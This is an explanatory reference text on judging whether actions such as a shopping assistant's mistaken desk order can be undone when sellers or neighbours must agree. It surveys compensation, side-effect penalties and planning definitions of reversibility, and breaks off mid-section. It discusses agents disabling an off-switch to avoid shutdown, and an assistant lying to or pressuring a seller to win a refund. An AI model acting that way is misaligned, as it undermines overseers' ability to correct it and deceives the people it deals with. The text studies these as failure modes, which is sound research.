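# Estimating whether an action can be undone when other people must agree

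## What it means to undo an action, and where other people come in

Undoing, or reversing, an action means taking later steps that remove its effects. Reversibility matters before anyone acts because mistakes that can be undone call for less care. People can reverse some actions alone, such as by moving a file back to its original folder. Many other reversals depend on someone else, such as a shop refunding a purchase, a bank returning a transfer, a platform restoring an account, or a friend releasing someone from a promise. Any of them may be slow, unable or unwilling to help. In these cases, estimating reversibility largely means estimating what other people will do.

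Suppose a software shopping assistant orders a 400-euro desk that its user did not want. The steps needed to undo the order depend on how far it has progressed.

If the user notices within the hour, while the desk is still in the warehouse, the assistant can cancel the order on the order page. The seller's system then takes the desk off the packing list and releases the 400 euros. Nobody at the shop has to decide anything, but the shop's and the bank's software both have to work.

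A day later the desk is on a lorry and the cancel button has gone. The seller must ask the carrier to return the desk, and the carrier must find it and send it back. If that fails, the user must refuse the delivery. Somebody pays for shipping both ways, and the seller refunds the price once the desk is back.

By the end of the week, the user has opened the box and screwed on two of the desk's legs. To return the desk, the user must take it apart and pack it, a carrier must collect it, and the seller must inspect it and accept it, perhaps with a deduction for scratches.

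A month later, the user has sold the desk to a neighbour for 300 euros. The seller might still take it back, but the user no longer has it. The neighbour must first agree to sell it back, and the seller must then agree to accept a second-hand desk on an old order. If either refuses, the purchase can't be undone.

### Restoration and compensation

Cancelling before dispatch comes close to restoration, a return to the earlier state, because the desk is on its shelf and the money is in the account. Returning the opened desk is compensation, which creates a different state that the affected people accept as equivalent. The user has most of the money, the seller has a desk with screw holes, and both consider the matter closed.

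Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, derived the computer transaction from contract law. A deal binds the parties once they have made it, and they adjust a bad deal by "further compensating transactions (including legal redress)". If an employer underpays someone, the employer makes another payment, and the record of the first one stays. Bookkeepers had long followed the same rule of annotating an error and adding a correcting entry, never altering the books. Gray also set apart "real" actions, such as a cash dispenser paying out notes, which the computer cannot later undo.

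Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, turned compensation into a procedure. A saga is a long job divided into steps T1, T2, …, Tn. Each step takes effect as soon as it finishes, so other users of the database need not wait for the whole job. The programmer provides a compensating step for each one, C1 for T1 and so on. If the job breaks off after step j, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order, making the full sequence T1, …, Tj, Cj, …, C1.

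The paper's example is an airline reservation. Suppose a flight has 80 reservations, the saga adds one, and five other people then book, bringing the total to 86. Resetting the database count to 80 would erase those five later bookings. The compensating step instead subtracts one, leaving 85. This undoes the saga's reservation "from a semantic point of view" without restoring the earlier state.

Some effects remain even after a compensating step runs. Garcia-Molina and Salem note that the system does not try to notify other transactions that may have seen the original step's result. A later paper on the same technique, *A Formal Approach to Recovery by Compensating Transactions*, adds that the final state may differ from what it would have been without the original step. For example, cancelling a flight booking does not reverse the decision of another traveller who found the flight full and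 took the train.

Restoration can therefore be the worse of the two aims. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this on files that a software agent had edited and that a second writer had then changed in a separate paragraph. Putting back the saved copy recovered the original text exactly but erased the second writer's work in all four variants of the file. A merge that removed only the agent's edit kept the later work in all four. Where both edits fell on the same line, the merge left the file unchanged. These were small, staged tests with one writer acting after the other, but however often this happens, undoing a change that other people have built on takes something from them. The neighbour who has furnished a study around the desk is in the same position as the second writer.

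The same authors set three conditions for exact restoration: a complete record of the prior state must exist, the actor must already be able to write that state back "without another person's intervention", and no outside party can have seen, received or acted on the change. The desk order fails the second condition as soon as it needs a person at the shop, and it fails the third once the seller has acted on it. Most dealings between people can therefore at best end in compensation.

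### Unilateral, owed and discretionary reversal

A reversal is unilateral if the agent can complete it without anyone else's cooperation. Examples include deleting a draft that nobody has read and taking the desk out of the online basket before paying. Every other reversal has at least one counterpart, a person or institution whose cooperation the agent needs.

Counterparts differ in what they owe. A landlord who holds the deposit on an undamaged flat has a duty to return it when the tenant leaves. The return is an owed reversal, though landlords sometimes fail to carry it out. A friend who has been promised help carrying boxes on Saturday is free to refuse to release the person who promised. That reversal is discretionary, as is any by the neighbour, who never owed anything. The seller of the desk owes a refund while the buyer has a right to cancel, under the law or the shop's own terms.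 After that, the seller may still grant one as a favour.

If the other party is obliged to reverse the action, the agent has to confirm that the duty exists and then learn how reliably similar parties fulfill it. If the reversal is discretionary, the agent has to predict whether the other party will choose to grant it.

Recent classifications of software agents' actions only partly account for the need for other people's agreement. In *Revisable by Design*, Zhai, Li and Wang (2026) sort actions into four classes: idempotent (reading a file changes nothing), reversible (an exact inverse exists, as deleting a file reverses creating it), compensable (one cancels a booked ticket for a fee, or follows an email with a correction) and irreversible (a settled financial transaction, or unique data deleted without a backup). They trace the scheme to sagas and sensibly conclude that if a user changes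 their mind after a compensable action, no amount of planning avoids the fee or extra work of compensating. But they classify the action alone and treat compensation as something the agent carries out, so their scheme leaves out a counterpart who refuses. The sender of a settled payment can't reverse it alone, yet the recipient can send the money back the same afternoon. Waghmare and Sufi come closer to including other people, because their "hard to recover" class covers any action whose recovery needs a human or an outside process. By default, the agent asks its user before each such action. That is cautious, but the class doesn't distinguish an action that can be undone with a phone call to a carrier from one that can be undone only if a neighbour gives back a desk they love.

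Sagas have the same gap. Among the harder cases, Garcia-Molina and Salem mention a letter, which one compensates for by sending a second letter explaining the problem, and a printed cheque, which one compensates for by sending the bank a stop-payment message. A fired missile may have no compensating step. If a compensating step fails, they say, the system can neither finish the job nor abandon it until an alternative program or a human programmer resolves the failure. The failures they have in mind are missing files and faulty code. A programmer can't fix a bank's refusal to stop a payment when the message arrived in time.

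In *The Human Condition* (1958), the philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that acting among others starts processes that one can neither foresee nor take back. She saw forgiveness as the remedy for this irreversibility because it releases the doer from the consequences of the deed. This remedy depends on other people, since "no one can forgive himself". Arendt had in mind everyday trespasses, which people commit without knowing what they do, and left aside crime and willed evil. Forgiveness does not repair the damage, but it changes what the doer still has to answer for, and only the person wronged can grant it.

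Arendt went further and held that "the act of forgiving can never be predicted", whereas revenge is an automatic reaction that one can expect and even calculate. Taken strictly, this would rule out any estimate of a discretionary reversal, which seems too strong for the cases here. It may be impossible to predict whether one particular friend will forgive one particular betrayal, but a shop that sometimes refunds late returns out of goodwill does so at some rate, which can be measured. Arendt's remedy for the uncertainty of the future, making and keeping promises, fits the problem better. A promise turns a discretionary reversal into an owed one, because the seller who agrees in advance to take the desk back has given up the freedom to refuse.

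### Why "is it reversible?" is an incomplete question

The desk order has no reversibility as such. One has to say by whom, by when, at what cost and to whose satisfaction.

A user may be able to reverse an action that the assistant cannot, for example when the assistant can press "cancel" but has no access to the user's bank. Waghmare and Sufi therefore assess each action relative to a principal, the actor whose existing authority and means of recovery are being considered. Reversibility also depends on time, because options lapse. The cancel button disappears when the lorry leaves, and a refund that arrives in March does not help a user whose rent is due in February. It depends on price too, since the neighbour who refuses to sell the desk back for 300 euros might accept 600. A great deal can be reversed if there is no limit on the price, but almost nothing that has left the warehouse can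 be reversed for free.

Satisfaction is the condition people most easily overlook. In Waghmare and Sufi's scheme, a compensated state may differ from the original by a bounded amount that the principal accepts. For the desk, the principal is the user's side. But the seller and the neighbour also have a stake, and a user who bullies the shop into a refund has satisfied one party at another's expense. Compensation as defined above requires the people affected to accept the result, which is harder to achieve and to check than the principal's acceptance alone. A complete question would be whether the assistant can, within 14 days and for no more than 40 euros, get the user's money back on terms the seller accepts.

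### States, actions and chances

These estimates use terms from the theory of decision processes. A state describes everything that affects what happens next, such as where the desk is, who holds the money and how many days have passed. An action is something the agent can do in a state, such as asking for a refund. The transition probability, written P(s′ | s, a), is the chance that action a, taken in state s, leads to state s′. With the opened desk in the flat, asking for a refund might lead to an agreed return with probability 0.7, to a refusal with 0.25 and to silence with 0.05. These probabilities can depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects them. For example, the state in which the seller has already refused twice is different from the state in which the seller hasn't been asked yet.

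A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state. For example, a buyer's policy might be to ask the seller for a refund, ask again after a week of silence, and sell the desk second-hand if the seller refuses. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later outcomes count for less. If γ is 0.98 per week, a 400-euro refund that arrives after six weeks counts as 400 × 0.98⁶, or about 354 euros.

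This notation represents the seller's decision only as a probability, 0.7, just as it would represent the chance of a lorry breaking down. Side-effect penalties such as relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, which score an action by the states or goals the agent can still reach, don't distinguish the two either. For some purposes that does no harm. But unlike a lorry, a seller can be asked in advance, can be made a promise, and has the right to refuse. It therefore helps to separate out the consent probability, which is the chance that a counterpart agrees to a reversal when the agent asks by permissible means. The definition requires permissible means because a threat might raise the chance of a refund without making the seller any more willing.

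### The value of not committing yet

Arendt remarked that modern science and technology carry irreversible action into nature, where no remedy exists for what people have done. A purchase can be undone if the seller agrees to a refund, but no one's agreement can undo the draining of a wetland. Economists took up such cases in the 1970s. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher showed that uncertainty about environmental costs will in certain important cases lower the net benefit of an activity, and that efficient policy will then generally restrict the activity somewhat. This work led to the idea of quasi-option value, which the OECD defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It requires irreversibility, uncertainty and a chance to learn more. In *Quasi-Option Value* (1985), Fisher and Hanemann explained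 that the original argument strengthens the case for postponing when information arrives with time whether or not one goes ahead. The argument doesn't apply where one can learn only by acting.

In the desk example, suppose the assistant thinks it 80 per cent likely that the user wants the desk. If the user does want it, the desk is worth 500 euros to them and costs 400, a gain of 100. If not, it can be resold for 250, a loss of 150. Ordering at once therefore has an expected value of 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 150 = 50 euros. If the assistant instead asks the user when they are home this evening, and orders only if they say yes, the expected value is 0.8 × 100 = 80 euros. Waiting is worth 30 euros more, provided that the price holds and the delay causes no other loss.

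That figure assumes that nobody will take the desk back. If the seller is certain to refund it in full at no cost to the user, ordering at once is also worth 80 euros, and waiting gains nothing. If the seller agrees to the refund with probability q, the advantage of waiting is 30 × (1 − q) euros, which is 15 euros when q is 0.5 and 3 euros when q is 0.9.

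## Scoring reversibility by what the agent can still reach

In the desk example, the advantage of waiting depended on q, the chance that the seller agrees to a refund. The two side-effect penalties mentioned earlier, relative reachability and attainable utility preservation, have no separate term for such a chance. Both come from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which software learns by trial and error to collect a numerical reward.

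These researchers were working on a different problem, which was how to keep an agent from causing unwanted side effects. A designer who rewards a robot for carrying a box across a room may forget to mention the vase in its path, and nobody can list everything a robot should leave alone. A side-effect penalty avoids the need for such a list by lowering the agent's reward when it changes its surroundings more than the task requires.

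### Reachability and relative reachability

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, defined the reachability of a state y from a state x as

R(x; y) = max over π of E[γᴺ]

Here π is a policy, N is the number of steps the agent needs to get from x to y under that policy, γ is a discount factor and E is the average over chance outcomes. If the agent never reaches y, γᴺ counts as 0. The maximum is over policies. With γ at 0.99, a state the agent can certainly reach in ten steps has a reachability of 0.99¹⁰, or about 0.90. Setting γ to 1 gives undiscounted reachability, which is the probability that the agent ever reaches y under the best policy.

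The simplest penalty is 1 − R(s; b), where s is the present state and b is a baseline state that the agent ought to be able to get back to. It has an obvious flaw. After any irreversible step the penalty is at its maximum, so an agent that has broken one vase loses nothing by breaking a hundred. Relative reachability corrects this by looking at all states:

d(s; b) = (1/|S|) × Σ max(R(b; z) − R(s; z), 0)

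|S| is the number of states, and the sum runs over every state z. For each z, one takes the reachability from the baseline, subtracts the reachability from the present state, and counts a gain as zero. The penalty is the average loss. The agent then receives r − β × d, where r is the reward for its task and β is a weight that the designer chooses. With a suitable β, breaking eggs for an omelette is still worthwhile, but breaking a vase to save two steps is not.

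Krakovna and colleagues tested the difference in a gridworld, a small simulated floor of squares, where a box blocked the way to the goal. On the short route, the agent pushed the box into a corner and could not get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushed the box to a square where it could still move it. Both routes made the exact starting position unreachable, so agents with the simple penalty took the short route. Agents with relative reachability took the longer route, because a cornered box makes many more states unreachable.

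### Compared with what?

The result also depends on the baseline. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began, so every irreversible change counts against the agent, including changes that other people make. In another of the gridworlds, a conveyor belt carries a sushi dish to a hungry diner. The agent could reach its goal equally fast with or without touching the dish, but under this baseline the relative reachability agents took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi is irreversible. The paper's term for this is interference.

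The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing from the start. The diner eats in that world too, so the agent has no reason to step in. But this baseline has a different fault, called offsetting. In a third gridworld, the agent earned a reward for lifting a vase off a belt that would otherwise have destroyed it. The vase is broken in the inaction baseline, so an agent that saved it kept being penalized for the difference. With discounted relative reachability, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. Similarly, a shopping assistant might deliver a desk that its user wanted and then return it.

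The stepwise inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is penalized for each change once, when it makes it, so the penalty gives it no reason to undo its own successes later. To catch delayed harm, the method compares two simulated futures, one in which the agent acts and then does nothing, and one in which it does nothing throughout. Relative reachability with this baseline produced the desired behaviour in all three gridworlds.

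However, the stepwise baseline can fail to reward an agent for undoing the effects of its actions. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this serious drawback with a door. An agent opens the front door to go shopping, and unless it closes the door behind it, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door. From then on the broken vase is the default, so the agent gets no reward for closing the door. The paper returns to a baseline that runs from the start, and replaces the penalty with a reward for being able to complete possible future tasks. It proves that this version creates no incentive to interfere when the environment is deterministic, but an environment with an undecided seller is not deterministic.

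Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, concluded that no existing baseline correctly separates the by-products of a task, which the agent should reverse (the open door), from its results, which the agent should leave alone (the rescued vase). They add that doing nothing can be dangerous, as it is for a car on a motorway. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, favour some incentive to reverse recent changes but warn against reversing old ones, because other people may have made decisions that rely on them.

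### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replaced reachable states with achievable goals. Their method, attainable utility preservation (AUP), uses these formulas:

Penalty(s, a) = Σ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

Scale(s) = Σ Qᵢ(s, ∅)

r_AUP(s, a) = r(s, a) − λ × Penalty(s, a) / Scale(s)

The agent is in state s and considers action a, and ∅ stands for doing nothing. Each auxiliary goal i is a reward function separate from the task. Qᵢ(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent could expect for goal i if it took action a now and then followed the best policy for that goal. Both sums run over all the auxiliary goals. Dividing by Scale(s) turns the penalty into a proportion, so the units of the auxiliary rewards don't matter. The weight λ loosely reflects how strongly the designer suspects that the task reward is wrong.

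The auxiliary goals don't have to resemble anything the designer wants. Spilling paint on a factory floor makes most goals involving the floor harder to achieve, so it probably harms the correct goal too, whatever that is. AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that avoids being shut down becomes better able to pursue almost any goal, and the designers want to be able to shut it down.

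Turner and colleagues tried the method in five gridworlds. The agent could move in four directions or stand still, and an episode lasted at most 20 steps. It earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal square in four of the gridworlds and for rescuing a vase in the fifth. Causing the side effect took 2 points off a score hidden from the agent. They drew 30 auxiliary reward functions at random, and the main AUP agent planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model.

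| Gridworld | Side effect to avoid | AUP | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Options | Pushing a crate into a corner | passed | passed | failed |
| Damage | Bumping into a person who paces back and forth | passed | passed | failed |
| Correction | Disabling the off-switch | passed | failed | failed |
| Offset | Putting a rescued vase back on the belt | passed | failed | passed |
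| Interference | Stopping a pallet on its way to a person | passed | passed | passed |

Relative reachability failed Correction because avoiding shutdown makes no state harder to reach, and this penalty counts only losses. It failed Offset because Turner and colleagues ran it with discounting and the inaction baseline. They expect it would pass all five tests with the stepwise baseline and a penalty on both gains and losses. The results therefore reflect these two design choices more than the merits of using goals instead of states. A version of AUP that learned without a model of the environment also failed Correction.

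In further runs with that version, five random auxiliary goals were enough to protect the crate. Turner and colleagues infer that the ability to achieve one goal is correlated with the ability to achieve others, since otherwise it would probably take a huge number of random goals to include one that protected the crate.

### Later uses of AUP

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) moved AUP from grids with dozens of states to SafeLife, a suite of games with billions of states, in which patterns of living cells grow and die by simple rules. AUP used a single auxiliary goal, taken from a small neural network trained to compress each view of the game into one number. The paper counted damage to green cell patterns as the side effect. In the four tasks, AUP caused 28, 39, 63 and about 75 per cent as much damage as the same learning algorithm without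 a penalty. It earned at least comparable reward in three tasks and less in the fourth. In two tasks, a crude penalty on any change from the starting state prevented more damage than AUP, but with some loss of reward.

Designers still had to set the weight λ by trial and error. Lindner and colleagues note that a designer who lowers it in fixed steps may jump straight from an agent that does nothing to one that does harm. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust λ during use, raising it after a harmful outcome and lowering it after a harmless one. They also replace the auxiliary goals with arbitrary scoring functions, such as the verdicts of smaller language models, and penalise an action by how far its scores differ from those of a cautious default. They prove that the long-run rate of harm stays at or below a target the user sets, provided enough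 caution eventually prevents harm. In tests on software repair and on text games with ethical choices, the observed rates came close to the targets. An estimate of whether a seller will agree could serve as one of the scores, but someone would have to produce that estimate first.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) ranks five objectives for an agent that should accept correction. A version of AUP is fourth, below deference to humans, access to the off-switch and truthfulness, and above the task itself. This version uses the agent's beliefs about a state it cannot fully observe.

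For agents built on language models, developers have mostly used other methods. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) describes tests that look for risky actions in simulated tools. It also describes guards that check an agent's tool calls from outside, including one that blocks calls that are hard to reverse.

### The seller as a probability

In *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment* (2024), Rustagi and Saisubramanian observe that earlier work on side effects mostly dealt with single agents or treated other agents as part of the environment. In the SafeLife study, Turner and colleagues state that they "neither assume nor model the presence of another agent". Even the person in the Damage gridworld is an object that moves back and forth and vanishes when the agent touches it. The 2020 survey *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete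 Knowledge of AI Systems* classifies side effects as deterministic or probabilistic. Under this classification, being stuck with a desk because the seller refuses a refund is simply a probabilistic effect.

None of these papers works through a refund, so the worked cases from here on are this reference's own analysis. Suppose the user has paid for the desk and the assistant can ask for a refund once per step. The seller grants each request with probability p, regardless of how often the assistant has asked before. Let R be the reachability of the refunded state. One request takes one step and either succeeds or leaves the assistant where it was, so

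R = 0.99 × (p + (1 − p) × R), which gives R = 0.99p / (1 − 0.99(1 − p))

This example computes the AUP penalty with a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 for every step on which the user holds the money. Not buying means holding the money forever, which is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. Buying is worth 1 for the present step plus 0.99 × 100 × R for the rest. The penalty is the difference between these two values. If the seller's first refusal is final, R is 0.99p.

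| Chance p per request | Requests needed on average | Undiscounted reachability | Discounted reachability | AUP penalty | AUP penalty if the first refusal is final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 0.98 | 2 | 50 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 1 | 0.83 | 17 | 94 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 1 | 0.50 | 50 | 98 |

Without discounting, the refund counts as fully reachable for any p above zero, because an agent that can ask forever will eventually succeed. Some planning methods make a similar assumption, called fairness, that an action repeated forever produces each of its possible outcomes infinitely often. This is reasonable for a dice roll, but a seller who has refused 60 requests has probably blocked the sender, so further requests are unlikely to produce a refund.

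Discounting helps, but only by penalizing delay. At p = 0.5 the penalty for buying is 2 if the assistant can keep asking and 50 if it cannot. Dividing by the scale, which is 100 here, and multiplying by the λ of 0.67 that Turner and colleagues used gives final penalties of 0.013 and 0.335. The result therefore depends heavily on whether the seller's "no" is final, which the designer has to know before building the model. In the table, a seller who grants one request in a hundred, and whom the assistant can ask without limit, produces the same penalty of 50 as a seller who gives a single fifty-fifty answer, though most people would regard the purchase from the second seller as far easier to undo.

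The stepwise baseline adds a complication like the one with the door. Suppose the right to ask for a refund expires today and p is 0.5. If the assistant does nothing, the money is gone, and the auxiliary goal is worth 0. If it asks, the goal is worth 0.99 × 0.5 × 100, or 49.5. AUP penalises changes in both directions, so the penalty before scaling is about 50 for buying the desk and about 50 again for trying to return it. A user's instruction to get the money back may outweigh the second penalty. Relative reachability ignores gains, so it does not penalise the attempt to return the desk.

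### When the best policy is a dishonest one

Both measures take a maximum over policies. It is explicit in R(x; y) and implicit in AUP, where Qᵢ is defined for the best possible pursuit of each auxiliary goal. The maximum makes sense for a crate, since it doesn't matter how the agent gets it out of the way as long as nothing breaks, but the choice of means matters a great deal when the agent is dealing with people.

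Suppose the seller's first answer is final. An honest request ("the user no longer wants it") succeeds with probability 0.3, and a false claim that the desk arrived damaged succeeds with probability 0.9. The undiscounted reachability of the refund is 0.9, because the best policy is to lie. With the same auxiliary goal as before, the AUP penalty for buying is about 11. It would be about 70 if the agent could only make honest requests.

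This does damage even if the agent never tells the lie. AUP agents use their auxiliary goals only to compute the penalty and don't carry out the policies behind them. But an assistant that would never lie still buys the desk as if it had a nine in ten chance of getting the money back, when its real chance is three in ten. The purchase also appears more reversible when the seller is more gullible.

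A defender of these measures can reply, largely correctly, that the fault lies in the inputs. The mathematics doesn't require modeling a seller as someone who can be asked any number of times and answers at random each time, or taking the maximum over policies that include lying. One can model people in more detail and restrict the policies.

Suppose half of all sellers grant nine requests in ten, and the other half never grant any. A first request then succeeds with probability 0.45. A model that treats each repeated request as an independent draw with that probability gives an undiscounted reachability of 1. A model that distinguishes the two kinds of seller gives the correct value, 0.5, because asking again doesn't change an unwilling seller. With discounting, the figures are 0.98 and 0.49. Both models use the same formula, so the error comes from how the first model describes the seller.

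We can exclude lies by taking the maximum over H, the set of policies that use only permissible means, instead of over all policies. The refund's reachability then falls from 0.9 to 0.3. Krakovna and colleagues suggested a milder remedy for a related problem, which was to add a term for the reward an agent gives up on the way to a state. Here that term would be a penalty for lying. In the refund example, the penalty would have to exceed 0.6 before honesty scored higher, and a more effective lie would need a larger penalty, so excluding lies altogether is safer.

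Nayebi's ranking, which puts truthfulness before low impact, resembles this restriction but applies only to the messages that the agent sends. A message counts as truthful only if the true state and the agent's observations support every sentence in it. If one of the auxiliary measures is "the refund is attainable", its value may still depend on a lie that the agent would never tell, unless the designer also restricts how that value is calculated. A truthful assistant can also still pressure the shop by sending a hundred requests in a night or by threatening bad reviews that it intends to post.

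Suppose the designer's model predicts how the seller responds to each kind of request and when a refusal is final, and H contains only permissible requests. The reachability of the refund is then the probability that the seller consents, discounted for delay. The defence works, but it requires the designer to supply the consent probability, which the measure seemed to make unnecessary. AUP also loses much of its appeal, which was that a few random goals could stand in for knowledge of what matters. Random goals contain no information about how a particular shop treats late returns or which ways of asking are fair.

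### Counting other people's welfare

Naiff and Goel call relative reachability and AUP "indexical" because both measure what the agent itself can attain. An assistant could leave the seller with a ruined desk and receive no penalty, as long as its own options stayed the same.

Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, changed whose prospects count. In their basic set-up the agent finishes its task first, and other people then act in the world it leaves behind. Until the end the agent receives α₁ × r, its own reward times a weight. On reaching a final state f it receives

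α₁ × r + γ × α₂ × Σ P(V) × V(f)

Each V is a possible value function, giving the total reward that someone else can expect from f onward, and P(V) is the probability that it is the right one. α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients. If α₂ is 0, the agent ignores everyone else's reward, and if α₁ is 0, it ignores its own. One variant replaces the average with the worst case. Another replaces V(f) with the smaller of V(f) and V(s₀), where s₀ is the initial state, so that the agent loses reward for leaving people worse off but gains none for leaving them better off.

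In another experiment, two agents acted at the same time, and the formula added the other's reward, weighted by α₂, at every step. Both agents had to build a box in a workshop with only one key. An agent with α₂ near 0 left with the key and scored −24, while the other scored −123. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the other's by 90, so the first agent began to return it once α₂ passed 1/90, or about 0.011. With α₂ above 1, it let the other go first, and its score became −33 and the other's −25. A very small weight on the other's reward thus prevented most of the harm, at least when the agent knew exactly what the other needed.

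In another example, a garden is on the shortest path to an exit. Its owner, called Alice in the later paper, loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. An agent that cares about her a little goes around. One that cares ten times as much gives up 50 points to build a fence, which also forces a third person, Bob, to take the longer path. The agent never asks Alice whether she wants a fence or Bob whether he minds the detour.

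That omission matters more for reversals than for flower beds. Suppose the neighbour who bought the second-hand desk would be equally content with the desk or with 350 euros. An assistant that took the desk and left 400 euros would raise the neighbour's expected return by 50 euros and please its user. Under the considerate reward, this is an improvement for everybody. The neighbour would rightly call it theft, because nobody had asked.

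Welfare and consent can also diverge in the other direction. Suppose that releasing someone from a promise to help a friend move would leave the friend worse off by the equivalent of 60 euros and the promisor better off by 50. An agent that weighs both people's welfare equally concludes that the release does more harm than good and never asks for it, even though the friend might have gladly granted it.

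One can try to repair this by giving the neighbour a large loss when their wishes are overridden. The assistant then leaves the desk alone in most cases, but it will still override the neighbour's refusal if the user gains enough or the caring coefficient is small enough. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) restates a version that comes closer to protecting choice. It rewards the agent for leaving other people able to start the tasks they may want to do, and keeping one's desk could be such a task. There too, α₂ acts as a "budget" for how much the agent will give up to preserve that ability. The other people in the model follow fixed policies, and "human actions are not explicitly modelled", so the model could include a person's answer to a request only as another transition probability.

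Research on multiple agents has mostly addressed responsibility for harm. Rustagi and Saisubramanian consider warehouse robots that cause no trouble individually but block a corridor when several carry large shelves through it together. A central monitor computes the joint penalty and divides it according to how much each robot could have reduced it. If the joint penalty is 10, the highest possible, and one robot could have reduced it to 2 while the other could not have reduced it at all, their formula assigns about 6.4 to the first and 3.6 to the second. This determines which robot should change course, but the people who need the corridor have no part in the decision.

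*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) goes further than a weighted sum by giving the agent's concern for others a veto. In a small simulated world, people ask for water that may be clean or poisoned. The agent rates each action by the level of harm it can guarantee not to exceed, judged by the recipient's own state, and takes the lowest rating when several people are affected. If any actions meet a fixed threshold, the agent must choose among them, whatever its own reward. This veto would stop an assistant from accepting a serious harm to the neighbour in exchange for a large gain for the user. But the list of harms includes only poisoning and failing to bring water in time, not acting against someone's refusal, so the assistant that swaps the desk for 400 euros would pass.

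Value functions are still useful as evidence. If the assistant knows that the neighbour would be as happy with 350 euros as with the desk, it has reason to expect that an offer of 400 euros will succeed. But it still has to make the offer and accept the answer, and the neighbour may have reasons to refuse that no estimate of their welfare includes.

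## Separating what the agent can undo alone from what needs help

Before a shopping assistant asks a seller or a neighbour to help undo an action, it needs to work out whether it can undo the action alone. Automated planning, the branch of AI that searches for sequences of actions leading from one state to another, has exact definitions of an action that an agent can undo. These definitions work well when the agent can act alone. When it needs help, a logic of games can identify the people who must provide it.

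### Reverse plans

Eiter, Erdem and Faber (2008), in *Undoing the effects of action sequences*, studied how an agent that has carried out some actions can return to the state it was in just before. A reverse plan is a sequence of further actions that always takes the agent back. Actions with no reverse plan are called "committed choices". Ordinary planning aims at a known goal, but a reverse plan has to lead back to whichever state the agent started from, which is generally unknown. Finding a reverse plan is intractable in general, so they propose computing a library of reverse plans in advance and looking one up when something goes wrong.

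An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Plan Reversals for Recovery in Execution Monitoring*, opens with a shopping agent that takes the wrong, more expensive milk from the shelf. If the agent notices before it reaches the till, it puts the milk back and takes the right one. The paper defines A′ as a reverse action for A if, whenever A leads from state S to state S′, carrying out A′ in S′ always leads back to S. In its main example, an agent throws a block at a target, and the block may land anywhere. Carrying the block back to its old place is a reverse action for the throw because it works wherever the block landed. The paper assumes a single agent, which is reasonable for unpaid milk because nobody has to agree to its return.

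*Determining Action Reversibility in STRIPS Using Answer Set and Epistemic Logic Programming* (Faber, Morak and Chrpa, 2021) later refined the definition. An action is uniformly reversible if one fixed sequence of actions undoes it in every state under consideration, and this reversibility is universal if those are all the possible states. Moving a file to the bin does not meet this definition, because the sequence that restores the file depends on which folder it came from.

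*Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (Daum, Torralba and colleagues, 2016) lets the undo plan vary with the situation, because whether an operation does lasting damage to a cloud server depends on the server's state at the time. Some operations that administrators use restart the server, which may overwrite settings they can't restore through the provider's interface.

They also define a looser property, rectifiability. An action is rectifiable if the agent can reach a state in which everything that was true before is true again, perhaps along with more. In one standard test problem, no action can undo rewinding a film. But rewinding removes only the fact that the counter stood at zero, and the agent can restore that by resetting the counter. Rectifiability is the closest that planning comes to compensation. However, the new state is at least as good only in terms of the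 goals that the agent can still reach, and nobody else has to accept it.

### When an action can turn out in several ways

When an order is placed, the desk may stay in the warehouse for a day or ship at once. *Weak and Strong Reversibility of Non-deterministic Actions* (Med, Chrpa and colleagues, 2024) extends the definitions to actions like this, which have several possible outcomes. The planner has a list of the outcomes but not their probabilities, and it can observe which one has occurred. The agent therefore needs a policy for undoing the action rather than a fixed sequence of steps.

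- An action is weakly reversible if, from every outcome, at least one course of events under the policy leads back to the starting state.
- It is strongly reversible if the policy is guaranteed to lead back eventually.
- It is irreversible if no policy offers even a chance of getting back from every outcome.

Suppose an agent airs a room by opening the door and the window, and a draught may break the window when the agent closes it. Airing the room is then only weakly reversible, because the window might close safely but isn't certain to. If the agent can shut the door first, and the window never breaks without a draught, the action is strongly reversible.

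Under these definitions, an action is irreversible if any of its possible outcomes can't be undone, however unlikely that outcome is. Closing the window in a draught is irreversible because the window may break and nothing in the model can repair it. This would still be true if the window broke only once in a million times. An order likewise counts as irreversible if the model includes a remote chance that the shop goes bankrupt and keeps the money.

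Med and colleagues illustrate strong reversibility with the example of loading packages onto a truck. Loading or unloading may fail and leave the package where it was, in which case the agent tries again. The undo policy therefore contains a loop that could in principle repeat forever. They still count the action as strongly reversible because, under the fairness assumption, unloading must eventually succeed if the agent keeps trying. Planners call a policy that relies on such a loop strong-cyclic.

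### What an undo costs

Canonaco, Pozanco and Borrajo (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Reversibility of Non-Deterministic Actions*, point out that an action may be reversible in principle but only through a long or expensive recovery. They give every action a positive cost and define two measures for an undo policy:

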